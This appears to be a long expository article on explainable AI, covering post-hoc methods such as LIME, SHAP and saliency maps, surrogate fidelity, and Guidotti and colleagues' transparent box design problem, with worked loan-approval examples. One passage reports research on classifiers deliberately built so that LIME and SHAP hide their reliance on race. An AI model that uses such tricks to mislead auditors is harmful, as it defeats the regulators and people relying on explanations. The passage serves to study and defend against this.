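# The transparent box problem in explainable AI, and whether symbolic systems solve it

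## Black boxes, post-hoc explanations and symbolic models

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Much of it deals with black boxes, which are predictive models whose reasoning people cannot follow. Owners keep some of these models secret, as the company behind COMPAS does with its score for the risk that an offender will reoffend. Other models are too large and complicated to follow even when people can inspect every number in them.

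Researchers can construct an explanation for a black-box model after it is built, or they can build a model that people can understand directly. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) named the second task the transparent box design problem (the transparent box problem, for short). The obvious candidates for solving it are symbolic models, which consist of readable units such as rules, trees and equations. Some also make the stronger claim that a symbolic model equivalent to a deep network would supply everything that post-hoc explanations leave out.

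Symbolic systems came first. Programmers wrote the rules of early expert systems by hand, so an explanation could in principle trace a result back to what the programmers knew. In *Explaining AI systems*, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) give the example of a toy classifier that measures how much of an animal's body is neck and returns "giraffe" above 30% and "cat" otherwise. In 2012 a neural network with 60 million adjustable numbers won the ImageNet image-recognition contest, working directly from the images rather than from hand-chosen measurements. Its error rate was 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up, according to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which also says there was "little insight" into how such networks worked. The American defence research agency DARPA issued a call for explainable AI in 2016, and Berkouk and colleagues count more than 15,000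 papers containing the phrase since then.

### Predictors, learners and networks

A predictor is a function that assigns a label to every possible combination of features. The features are the recorded facts about a case, and the label is the answer. For example, a bank might record whether an applicant has a steady income, a clean repayment record, and savings, and approve the loan if at least two of the three hold. These features have eight possible combinations, four of which lead to approval.

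A learner is a procedure that takes a dataset of past cases, each with its true label, and returns a predictor, so nobody has to write this function by hand. The learner uses one part of the data, the training set, to build the predictor. The rest is the test set, which is used to measure how often the predictor correctly labels cases not used in training.

A neural network is one kind of predictor that a learner can return. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. For the loan, one neuron is enough. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, it computes

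ReLU(income + record + savings − 1)

which comes to 0 if no condition or only one holds, 1 if two hold, and 2 if all three do. The bank approves whenever the result is above zero. One can also describe this as a threshold neuron: all three weights are 1, and the weighted sum has to reach 2.

A deep network arranges many neurons in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. When the network gives a wrong label during training, the training procedure shifts the weights and constants (together, the parameters) slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this correction many times.

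### Why the weights do not explain the network

A reader can see every number in such a network, and every step is school arithmetic. But even the single loan neuron can be hard to interpret. Training doesn't favour weights as tidy as 1, 1 and 1, and might instead produce 2.3 for income, 1.9 for the repayment record and 2.6 for savings, with a threshold of 3.1. That neuron computes the same function, because any two of the weights add up to more than 3.1 and no single weight reaches it. But a person who reads the weights will wrongly guess that savings matter most, when the three conditions are in fact interchangeable. To find this out, the reader has to work through the combinations of conditions. There are eight combinations for three conditions, and about 1.1 trillion for forty.

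Size alone is enough to make real networks opaque. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) attributes this kind of opacity to the limits of human short-term memory. A diagnostic system often contains millions of weights, and a doctor who examined them would not learn how it reaches a diagnosis.

Most of a network's parts also have no assigned meaning. In the loan neuron, the input "savings" means savings, but the inputs to a neuron deep inside a network are the outputs of other neurons, and nobody assigned those a meaning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that designers specify how models learn but not what they learn. Training can give a neuron a single meaning. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe an ideal image classifier in which every neuron has one,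 so that one neuron responds only to the colour red and another only to a dog's snout. Some neurons in real networks are like this, but they seem to be rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

Elhage and colleagues explain such neurons by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. This can happen if each feature is rare and the network tolerates some interference between them. They demonstrated it in small networks trained on synthetic data, one of which represented five features in two dimensions, but said they did not know how far the result applies to real networks. Mechanistic interpretability is a research programme that tries to recover what the internal parts of trained networks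 compute. Barez and colleagues report that its explanations are often incomplete and that the analysis scales poorly to large models and complex behaviour.

### One function in several symbolic forms

The loan function looks quite different as a decision tree. Each internal node of a tree is a test on one feature, each branch is a result of the test, and each leaf carries a label:

```
steady income?
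├─ yes: clean record?
│       ├─ yes: approve
│       └─ no:  savings?
│               ├─ yes: approve
│               └─ no:  refuse
└─ no:  clean record?
        ├─ yes: savings?
        │       ├─ yes: approve
        │       └─ no:  refuse
        └─ no:  refuse
```

Every applicant follows exactly one path from the top to a leaf, and each path amounts to an if-then rule. A rule list puts such rules in order, and the first one whose conditions hold settles the case:

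```
if income and record,        approve
else if income and savings,  approve
else if record and savings,  approve
else                         refuse
```

Guidotti and colleagues point out that, because the rules are ordered, a reader cannot interpret one without the rules above it. In the loan list this affects only the last line, since "refuse" applies only once the three rules above have failed. Their survey also describes m-of-n rules, which hold when at least m of n conditions hold. The loan decision can be written as a 2-of-3 rule on one line.

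The logical formula for approval is (income AND record) OR (income AND savings) OR (record AND savings). The equivalent equation is y = ir + is + rs − 2irs, where i, r and s stand for the three conditions and y = 1 means approval. An equivalent program counts the conditions that hold and approves if the count is two or more.

All of these, and both versions of the neuron, give the same answer for all eight kinds of applicant, so they are the same function. Even among the symbolic forms, some make that function much harder for a person to recognise than others. The tree uses five tests and six leaves for what the program does in one sentence, and few people would recognise the equation as "any two of three" without trying some values.

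### Explaining a model after the fact

Post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to explain a trained model or its outputs without changing the model. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), it has long been the default for complex neural networks.

Such an account can cover a whole model or a single decision. Guidotti and colleagues call a model globally interpretable when a person can understand its whole logic and follow the reasoning to every possible outcome. Local interpretability means that a person can understand only the reasons for one particular decision. The loan tree is globally interpretable. A letter telling one applicant that she was approved because of her income and repayment record is a local explanation, and she could not work out from the letter alone whether her neighbour would have been approved. *From XAI to Stories* (2026)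 names SHAP and LIME as the two most widely used methods, and both explain one prediction at a time.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The method makes many altered copies of a single case by removing parts of it, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the black box on every copy and fits a small linear model to the black box's answers, giving more weight to the copies nearest the original. This linear model is a local surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black box only for cases close to the original. If a model predicts that a patient has the flu, the explanation might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. LIME is "model-agnostic" because it needs only inputs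 and outputs, so it works on any predictor. It can also reveal faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

SHAP is a feature attribution method that divides a prediction among the input features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a joint gain. SHAP starts from a base value, the expected output when none of the features are known, and then reveals the features one by one. Each feature changes the expected output by an amount that depends on the order, so SHAP averages that change over all possible orders to get the feature's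 contribution.

In the loan example, suppose that half of all applicants meet each condition, independently of the others, and count approval as 1 and refusal as 0. The base value is then 0.5. One applicant has a steady income and a clean record but no savings. If her income comes first, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 0.75; if it comes last, it rises from 0.5 to 1. Averaged over the six orders, her income contributes +1/3, her repayment record +1/3 and her lack of savings −1/6. Added to the base value, these give 1, the model's output. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only additive attribution in which the contributions sum to the output, a feature missing from the input gets nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes in a way that maintains or increases that feature's effect. Exact computation is hard for models with many features, so in practice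 SHAP relies on approximations.

A saliency map is an attribution for images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the derivative of a network's score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel. Each derivative measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives, and their magnitudes, displayed as an image, show where the score is most sensitive. The method needs the network's gradients, so unlike LIME, it does not work on every predictor. For the loan neuron with the untidy weights, the map would be the three numbers 2.3, 1.9 and 2.6 whenever the output is above zero. Saliency maps indicate which inputs matter to a prediction, but not how the network uses them.

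A global surrogate is a readable model that imitates the black box everywhere. It is trained like any other model, except that the black box's outputs replace the true labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists TREPAN, a 1995 method for extracting trees from neural networks, among the early cases. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, extracted decision trees from a model of diabetes risk and from a controller for cart-pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Their algorithm generates new inputs and labels them with the black box so that the tree does not overfit a small set of records. Imitating the black box everywhere is harder than imitating it locally, where a surrogate can stay simple because it covers only a small region, as *Leveraging Model-based Trees as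 Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) notes.

### Accuracy and fidelity

A surrogate is judged on accuracy and fidelity, and it can score higher on one than on the other. Accuracy is the share of a model's predictions that match the true labels. Fidelity is the share of a surrogate's predictions that match those of the black box it imitates.

Suppose the bank replaces its two-of-three rule with a black box that uses many more details about each applicant, and an analyst proposes the old rule as a surrogate for the black box. Here are ten past applicants, with A for approve and R for refuse. The "right decision" is the one that looks correct in hindsight.

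| Applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions met | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Right decision | A | A | A | A | A | R | R | R | R | R |
| Black box | A | A | A | A | R | R | R | R | R | A |
| Two-of-three rule | A | A | A | R | R | R | R | R | R | A |

The black box is wrong about applicants 5 and 10, so its accuracy is 80%. The rule makes the same two mistakes and is also wrong about applicant 4, so its accuracy is 70%. But it differs from the black box only on applicant 4, so its fidelity is 90%. A model that got all ten decisions right would be a worse surrogate. Its accuracy would be 100%, but its fidelity would be 80% because it would disagree with the black box on applicants 5 and 10. Anyone who wants to know why the bank turned down applicant 5 needs a surrogate that reproduces the black box's mistakes.

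Measured fidelities are often in this range. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) reports an average of 89% for trees distilled from deep networks that had been trained to behave more like trees, and describes that as trustworthy in most cases. The tree and the network still give different answers in about one case in nine. A fidelity score also covers only the records tested, so even ten matches out of ten would not show whether the two models agree on the eleventh applicant. Guaranteeing agreement on every applicant would require functional equivalence, meaning the same output for every possible input, which is easy to check with eight kinds of applicant but much harder with an image of a million pixels.

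## The definition of the transparent box problem and what would solve it

Guidotti and colleagues divide the work on black boxes into four problems. In three of them, the task is to explain a black box that somebody has already trained. In the fourth, the transparent box design problem, the task is to start from data alone and train a predictor that needs no separate explanation. The shorter name, "transparent box problem", does not seem to be an established term.

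### The four problems

| Problem | Starting point | What a researcher has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | Black box and dataset | A predictor that mimics the black box and that people can understand as a whole |
| Outcome explanation | Black box and dataset | A predictor that mimics the black box, with a reason for each single output |
| Inspection | Black box and dataset | A picture or text that shows how the black box behaves |
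| Transparent box design | Dataset | A predictor that people can understand on its own |

A bank with an opaque loan model could face all four problems. A set of rules that imitates the model for every applicant would be a model explanation, and a letter telling one applicant why she was refused would be an outcome explanation. A chart of how approvals rise with income would be inspection. Transparent box design would mean setting the opaque model aside and learning a readable one from past applicants' records.

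Guidotti and colleagues write each problem as the search for a function. Let X be the set of all possible combinations of features, Y the set of labels, and D a dataset of n past cases with their labels. A predictor is then a function from X to Y, and b is the black box. In slightly simplified notation, these are their definitions of model explanation (Definition 1) and transparent box design (Definition 4):

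```
Definition 1    f : (X → Y) × (Xⁿ × Yⁿ) → (X → Y)
                f(b, D) = c     c mimics b; c is globally comprehensible

Definition 4    L : (Xⁿ × Yⁿ) → (X → Y)
                L(D) = c        c is locally or globally comprehensible
```

Solving the model explanation problem requires a procedure f that takes the black box b and the dataset and returns a predictor c that mimics b and that people can understand as a whole. Solving the transparent box problem requires a learner L that takes only the dataset and returns a predictor c that people can understand, either as a whole or one decision at a time. Both definitions also require an "explanator", a function that derives a human-understandable explanation from c. If c is a decision tree, a global explanator might show every branch, and a local one might print the path for a single applicant.

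Definition 4 doesn't include a black box, so there is no model for c to mimic and no fidelity to measure. A transparent predictor may correctly handle cases that every existing network gets wrong. If a learner had found the two-of-three loan rule in past records, the rule would be a candidate solution even if the bank had never owned a neural network.

The same kind of model can address either the transparent box design problem or the model explanation problem, depending on what it learns from. Guidotti and colleagues list a method by Su and colleagues under transparent design because it learns two-level Boolean rules (ORs of ANDs, or ANDs of ORs) directly from labelled data. Lakkaraju and colleagues used a two-level rule model to approximate a black box, so their work is model explanation.

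L also has the same inputs and outputs as any ordinary learner. Definition 4 differs from ordinary machine learning only in requiring the predictor to be "comprehensible", a word the survey does not define precisely. A predictor is comprehensible if a global or local explanation is available, and an explanation is something a human can understand. In their conclusion, Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not agree on what an explanation is, and that no work has seriously tried to quantify how comprehensible an explanation is to people.

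The twelve methods they file under transparent design give a better idea of what researchers had in mind. Seven learn rules, three use prototypes (typical cases that each stand for a group of similar ones), one learns a tree with a small additive model at each leaf, and one scores each feature's contribution. Several of the rule learners include what the definition leaves out. One version of Su and colleagues' method minimises the sum of the number of errors and the number of features in the rule, so it explicitly trades accuracy against size. A method by Wang and colleagues lets the user set the size and shape of the rule set to suit what counts as interpretable in the field.

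At least two of the twelve do not fit the definition, so the limits of the problem were not clear even to Guidotti and colleagues, who defined it. The feature-scoring method by Kononenko and colleagues explains individual predictions of any black box, which is outcome explanation. Guidotti and colleagues concede that Mahendran and Vedaldi's work, which uses the internal representations of a network, is mainly image reconstruction.

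### Three predictors that test the definition

Definition 4 admits predictors that nobody would want. The simplest is one that always gives the most common label. Suppose the bank also screens card payments for fraud, and 10 payments in every 1,000 are fraudulent. A learner counts the labels in the data and returns a predictor that answers "legitimate" to everything. One sentence explains the whole model, so it is globally comprehensible and satisfies Definition 4. A learner that ignored the data and always returned this predictor would also satisfy the definition.

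Guidotti and colleagues clearly did not intend this. Before the definitions, they write that all four problems share the goal of an "interpretable and accurate predictive model". After them, they describe transparent methods as attempts to provide an interpretable model "without sacrificing the accuracy of a black box" trained for the same task. They therefore saw accuracy as part of the problem, but they include it only as a comparison in the prose and give no figure for how much loss is acceptable.

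Adding accuracy to the definition does not always exclude the trivial predictor. If 10 of 1,000 payments are fraudulent, the predictor that always answers "legitimate" is 99% accurate. A black box that catches 8 of the 10 frauds and wrongly flags 8 legitimate payments also makes 10 mistakes, so the trivial predictor could replace it without losing accuracy. The F1 score, which the survey mentions as an alternative, distinguishes them. It combines the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent (8 of 16 for the black box) with the share of frauds caught (8 of 10). The black box scores about 0.62, and the trivial predictor scores 0 because it catches no fraud.

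A lookup table of the training data is a harder case. It stores every past applicant with the correct label, and for a new applicant it returns the label of an identical past one, or "refuse" if there is none. With the three yes/no conditions of the loan example, the table has at most eight rows and anyone can read it. With forty conditions, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations. A table of a million past applicants would cover fewer than one in a million of them, and the bank would refuse anyone whose combination was new.

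That is a good reason to reject the large table as inaccurate, but it does not settle whether the table is comprehensible. The procedure can be stated in one sentence, every row is readable, and each approval comes with a reason of a sort, which is that the bank's records contain an identical applicant who deserved a loan. Yet someone who read all million rows probably still couldn't say what kind of applicant gets a loan. The table is clear at eight rows and useless as an explanation at a million, but the definition does not specify the size at which it stops being comprehensible.

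One of the twelve methods is designed to avoid this outcome. Bien and Tibshirani select prototypes so that every case is near one with the same label and not near any with a different label, and they use as few prototypes as possible. Without that limit, every case could be its own prototype, and the result would be close to a lookup table.

The third case is a decision tree with a million leaves. Unlike the lookup table, it could be very accurate. If the tree is balanced, each decision takes about twenty yes/no tests, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A loan officer could follow one applicant's path in a few minutes, so the tree is locally comprehensible, which is enough to qualify under Definition 4. Understanding the whole tree would require reading and remembering all of it. At ten seconds a leaf, the reading alone would take almost 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time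 work.

Researchers usually measure a model's size instead of asking whether people can comprehend it. Guidotti and colleagues found works that use the depth of a tree, the length of a rule, or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. These measures can give very different impressions of the same model. The large tree has a depth of 20, which sounds manageable, but it also has a million leaves.

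Any real threshold would also depend on the reader. Guidotti and colleagues name the time available and the reader's expertise as two dimensions of interpretability. Someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simpler explanation than someone processing a loan, and experts may prefer a larger model. But only a few of the works they reviewed considered expertise, and none ran real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation.

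### How later authors restate the problem

Later authors kept the idea of a model that people can understand directly, but they disagree about what it should be compared with. Hatherley and colleagues, who otherwise defend post-hoc explanations, treat transparent box design as a problem about performance. Transparent models can struggle to be as accurate as black boxes, and the aim is to replicate a black box's performance with a transparent model. This reading makes the survey's remark about accuracy central, which rules out most predictors of the "always legitimate" kind. But their example, a decision tree that approximates the rules an opaque model uses, is a surrogate and belongs under model explanation.

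The distinction matters because two models can perform equally well and still disagree often. In the earlier table of ten applicants, the black box was wrong about applicants 5 and 10. Suppose a transparent model is wrong about applicants 1 and 6 instead. Both models have an accuracy of 80%, but they give different answers for applicants 1, 5, 6 and 10, so the transparent model's fidelity to the black box is 60%. With two possible labels, two models that are each wrong in 5% of cases can disagree in 0% to 10% of cases. A bank that wants good decisions may not care which model it uses, but it could not use the transparent model to explain why the black box refused applicant 5.

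Other authors look for transparency inside neural networks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) covers networks that produce an explanation with each prediction. Researchers also call these networks "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" or "explainable-by-design". The network itself is supposed to be readable, so it does not have to match a second network.

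Many of these networks are built around a weighted sum:

f(x) = α₁(x)·x₁ + α₂(x)·x₂ + … + αₙ(x)·xₙ + constant

In an ordinary linear model, the weights are fixed numbers that a reader only has to learn once. Here, the network calculates new weights α for each input x. A loan applicant could see which weights the network used for her, but her neighbour would get different ones, and neither could tell from the formula how the network arrived at them. Ji and colleagues concentrate on weights that vary with the input because fixing them for all cases usually reduces the network to an ordinary linear model. A network with varying weights can satisfy Definition 4, which accepts local comprehensibility, while its overall logic remains opaque.

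Ji and colleagues also require that gradient-based training can adjust the whole network. This excludes ordinary decision trees, which Guidotti and colleagues used as their example of transparent design.

Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, in *Symbols and Neurons*, a systematic review of July 2026, organise the field by when symbols enter the picture. They sort 273 studies, published between January 2017 and June 2025, into three groups:

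| Approach | What researchers do | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Derive rules, trees or programs from a trained network | 79 |
| Injection | Use symbolic knowledge to guide or constrain a network's training | 71 |
| Hybrid design | Make symbolic reasoning part of how the system computes its output | 123 |

They define extraction as leaving the network unchanged and producing a symbolic model that approximates it on a target distribution, meaning the kinds of input that matter in practice. This is close to Definition 1. They cite the view of Garcez and colleagues (2001) that rules extracted from a large network should be sound, meaning true of the network, but may never be complete, meaning that they cover everything it does. An equivalent model would have to be both sound and complete.

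Injection usually changes the quantity that training minimises. In place of the ordinary loss, which measures the network's errors, the training procedure minimises

ordinary loss + λ × rule violations

where λ sets how heavily violations count. A bank could use this to discourage a network from ever refusing an applicant because she has more savings. A larger λ makes the network comply more closely, but it can reduce accuracy if the rules are wrong or incomplete. A penalty also does not guarantee that the network always obeys the rule, as Stan and colleagues point out. Even if it does, the bank knows one fact about the network's behaviour and may still not know how the network reaches its decisions.

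Hybrid designs come closer to Definition 4, since the symbolic part helps produce the output. For example, a network might identify the objects in an image and pass their names to a program that applies rules to them. The program's steps then serve as an explanation. The number of studies of hybrid designs grew from 46 in 2020–2022 to 69 from 2023 to June 2025. Over the same periods, injection studies rose from 18 to 42, while extraction studies fell from 37 to 35.

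These figures do not measure progress on the transparent box problem. Stan and colleagues treat purely symbolic learners as "adjacent" to their subject unless they explain or constrain a deep network, so the 273 exclude much of the work that most directly answers Definition 4. They also searched only English-language work in highly ranked venues and used a computational procedure to pick 535 representative papers from 3,749 before assessing the full texts, so the proportions describe a selection of the literature. Stan and colleagues call studies with human subjects "scarce" in their abstract, so for most of these systems there is little direct evidence that anyone understands them better.

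None of these works requires a transparent model to give the same output as a deep network for every input. Definition 1 comes closest, but "mimic" allows some disagreement, which researchers report as a fidelity score. The claim that an equivalent symbolic model would solve the problem therefore combines parts of two different problems. As in model explanation, the starting point is a given network, but the symbolic model must match that network exactly rather than imitate it, and the result is presented as a transparent design.

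### Five conditions for a solution

Guidotti and colleagues do not say what would count as a full solution, so the conditions below are a reconstruction. They combine Definition 4, the survey's remarks on accuracy, and the stronger claim about deep networks, and they fill the gaps found in the three test cases.

1. The model does the same task as the network, from the same inputs.
2. It is at least as accurate as the network on new cases. On the stronger reading, it gives the same output for every possible input.
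3. Its whole logic is open, with no opaque component left inside.
4. Its intended readers can use it to perform a stated task.
5. Its symbols mean what their labels say.

These requirements are demanding, but a model can meet them all, as the two-of-three rule does when it replaces the loan neuron. The rule uses the same three facts about the applicant, gives the same decision for all eight combinations, and has no hidden parts. A loan officer can apply it from memory, and "savings" has its ordinary meaning. The "always legitimate" predictor fails on accuracy once the measure accounts for missed frauds, and the large lookup table fails on new applicants. The million-leaf tree may meet every requirement except being usable by its readers.

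Requiring the same inputs rules out an easy way to make a model look transparent. The toy giraffe classifier is readable, but somebody has to measure the neck first, whereas an image network starts from pixels. If a second network does the measuring, the difficult part of the task happens inside that network and is as opaque as before. Guidotti and colleagues note that the standard interpretable models cannot be applied directly to images and text, and nine of their twelve transparent methods take only tables as input.

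A black box and a transparent model can also have different inputs without anyone noticing. Guidotti and colleagues warn that a black box may combine an applicant's answers with data from other sources. A transparent model that uses only the application form could not then match the black box in general, however good its rules.

Whether a symbolic model must be equivalent to the network or only accurate depends on what the model is for. A bank that plans to replace its network needs an accurate model, preferably one without the network's mistakes. If the bank keeps using the network and has to explain the network's decisions, the symbolic model has to reproduce those mistakes. An equivalent model has the same accuracy as the network, but a model can match the network's accuracy while making different mistakes.

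A symbolic model that is equivalent to a network on every input must also match it on inputs that nobody cares about. Guidotti and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and colleagues on images that are meaningless to people but that deep networks classify with 99.99% confidence, such as static noise labelled as a tomato. An equivalent symbolic model would need rules that classify the same noise as a tomato. Those rules would describe the network accurately and might help someone looking for its faults, but they would make the model longer, and the reader would learn nothing about tomatoes from them. Agreement on realistic inputs is a more modest aim, but it requires somebody to decide which inputs are realistic, and it doesn't guarantee agreement on the rest.

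Requiring the whole logic to be open is stricter than Definition 4, which accepts explanations of single decisions. This requirement comes from the stronger claim, which is about globally interpretable models. Many systems that combine networks with symbols do not meet it. Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, graded 191 studies on whether people can read the representation that links the network to the symbolic part and whether they can follow the decision. Both were implicit in 74 studies and only partly explicit in another 110, which leaves seven in the three higher categories.

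One of the 74 is a system by Marconato and colleagues. One network extracts features from an image, another turns them into concepts such as colour and shape or the value of a digit, and explicit rules then produce the answer. A reader can check that 3 and 5 make 8 but cannot see why the network read the first digit as a 3, so readable rules at the end of a system do not make the whole system readable. Zhang and Sheng put the system in their lowest category despite its explicit rules. A more lenient judge might have graded it higher, so their exact counts depend on the standard they used.

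The fourth condition makes comprehensibility testable by requiring researchers to say who the readers are, what they should be able to do, how much time they have and which tools they may use. The task might be to predict the model's output for a new case, find the smallest change that would reverse a decision, or spot a faulty rule. Only tests with people can show whether a particular model passes, and the same model can pass on one task and fail on another. A loan officer can trace one applicant through the million-leaf tree by hand but cannot summarise the lending policy. An auditor with a search tool could within seconds find every path that tests an applicant's age, even though no human could read the whole tree. Stan and colleagues write that symbolic form does not guarantee interpretability, which also depends on size, representation and presentation.

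Readable symbols can also mislead. Guidotti and colleagues observe that the usual definitions of interpretability assume that the terms in an explanation need no explanation themselves. This is often reasonable for a table of loan applicants, where the column headed "savings" records savings, but it is less safe when a network has learned the concepts. Their survey describes a classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but identified wolves solely by the snow in the background. A symbolic version might use the rule "if the animal has a wolf's muzzle, it is a wolf", with a detector labelled "wolf's muzzle" that responds to snow. The rule would be short and a reader could apply it, and the model might even be equivalent to the original classifier, but the explanation would be false. Stan and colleagues report that aligning named concepts with a network's internal representations is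 often the bottleneck in building such systems.

### One task, a class of tasks, or every network

Someone who says that symbolic systems solve the transparent box problem could be making any of three claims, and they need very different evidence.

The narrowest claim is that the problem has been solved for one task. Definition 4 begins with a given dataset, so a learner that returns a good transparent predictor for that dataset has solved that instance of the problem. For example, Letham and colleagues developed a method that learns lists of if-then rules for medical scoring and applied it to predicting strokes. If such a list is as accurate as the best black box and doctors can use it, the problem is solved for that prediction task, but not necessarily for X-rays or even other kinds of medical record.

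A broader claim is that the problem is solved for a class of tasks, such as all predictions from tables with a few dozen meaningful columns. For this to be true, a single learner, or a small family of them, would have to return a good transparent model for most datasets in the class. A few successes would be weak evidence, particularly if researchers chose the datasets because they suited the method. Proving that a readable model exists for each dataset would also not be enough, because the problem is to find a learner that produces it.

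The broadest claim is that every deep network has an equivalent symbolic model that meets the other conditions. A single counterexample would refute it, though successes on particular tasks would still stand. Counterexamples do not seem hard to find. Guidotti and colleagues report that standard image networks can easily fit training data with random labels. Suppose a network has memorised the outcomes of 50,000 coin flips, one for each of 50,000 images. There are 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of outcomes, but fewer than 2⁴⁹⁹⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 49,990 binary digits, so fewer than one sequence in a thousand can have a description that short. For almost all such networks, an equivalent model must therefore be at least about as long as the full list of outcomes, whatever symbolic language it uses. A reader could look up an image in it but could not learn a general rule from it, because the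 outcomes are random.

A defender of the claim can fairly reply that nobody would use a network that had memorised coin flips. But this narrows the claim to networks that have learned real regularities, and the defender would still have to show that those regularities are simple enough to write down and that people have words for them.

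## The argument from the shortcomings of post-hoc explanation

The case for wanting a symbolic equivalent of a deep network usually starts from what is wrong with post-hoc explanation. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Post-hoc explanations only approximate a deep network.
2. An approximation cannot serve the purposes for which people want explanations.
3. A model equivalent to the network leaves no such gap.
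4. Symbolic models are globally interpretable.
5. Researchers can obtain symbolic equivalents of deep networks.

If all five premises hold, a symbolic equivalent would supply everything that post-hoc explanation leaves out. The first two concern post-hoc explanation, the subject of this section. The other three concern symbolic models and come up in later sections.

### How far post-hoc explanations fall short

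A global surrogate with 90% fidelity is clearly an approximation. Saliency maps don't predict anything, so they have no such fidelity score, and researchers have had to test them in other ways.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change when the network loses what it learned. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. One method they tested, Guided BackProp, is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps did not change, even when every weight was random. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess at the labels of new images, but Guided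 BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces similar pictures.

This result does not apply to all saliency maps, although critics sometimes cite it as if it did. Plain gradient maps and GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer, changed as they should in both tests. Two other methods had mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values was no longer related to the original.

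The tests may also be less decisive than they look. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images used. Guided BackProp passed when the images were constructed to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label. The original procedure is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a network called HiT, whose maps changed substantially when its weights were random.

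A developer can also deliberately design a model so that post-hoc methods give misleading explanations of it. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided on race alone, yet LIME failed to rank race as the most important feature for 100% of the held-out COMPAS records, and SHAP failed to do so for 84%. *SHLIME* (2025) has since proposed a defence. The 2019 finding matters to a regulator who has to rely on explanations of a company's model, but it does not show how often these methods mislead people about models that were not designed to deceive.

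Even a correctly computed explanation can leave out what the reader needs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers methods, such as SHAP, that are linear and whose feature scores and base value add up to the model's output. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of its scores for each model. If the class of possible models is flexible enough, a feature's score from such a method reveals nothing about how the output responds to small changes in that feature.

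A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a bank scores applicants on savings alone, and the five amounts below are equally common:

| Savings (thousands) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Score from model B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

Both models have an average score of 0.5, and both give 0.6 to an applicant with savings of 2,000. SHAP therefore attributes +0.1 to her savings in both. But if she saves another 1,000, model A raises her score to 0.8 and model B lowers it to 0.2. The attribution is correct for both models, but she can't tell from it whether saving more would raise her score.

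*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related failure for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated features. It also reports a positive result for methods that score groups of features together, so some of the problem may come from scoring features one at a time.

### A post-hoc explanation that is exact

Some post-hoc explanations match the network exactly, within limits. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a logical model that reproduces a network's output on every masked version of one input. They divide the input into parts, such as ten patches of an image, and calculate numerical effects for every set of parts. An AND effect counts only when all the parts in the set are visible, and an OR effect counts when at least one is. For instance, a nose, tongue and cheek that are visible together might add to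 the score for "dog". Ten patches can be masked in 1,024 ways, and in each case the effects that count add up to the network's output.

The loan equation y = ir + is + rs − 2irs has this form, with only AND effects. Each pair of conditions has an effect of +1, and all three together have an effect of −2. If masking a condition means treating it as unmet, then masking different combinations of conditions for an applicant who meets all three produces all eight kinds of applicant, so the explanation of her case explains the whole model.

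Masking one image never produces another, so the guarantee covers only the image being masked. The guarantee also requires including all the effects, and ten patches have 1,023 possible AND effects and as many OR effects. Ren and colleagues find that most are close to zero. Keeping only the strong ones makes the explanation much shorter but approximate again.

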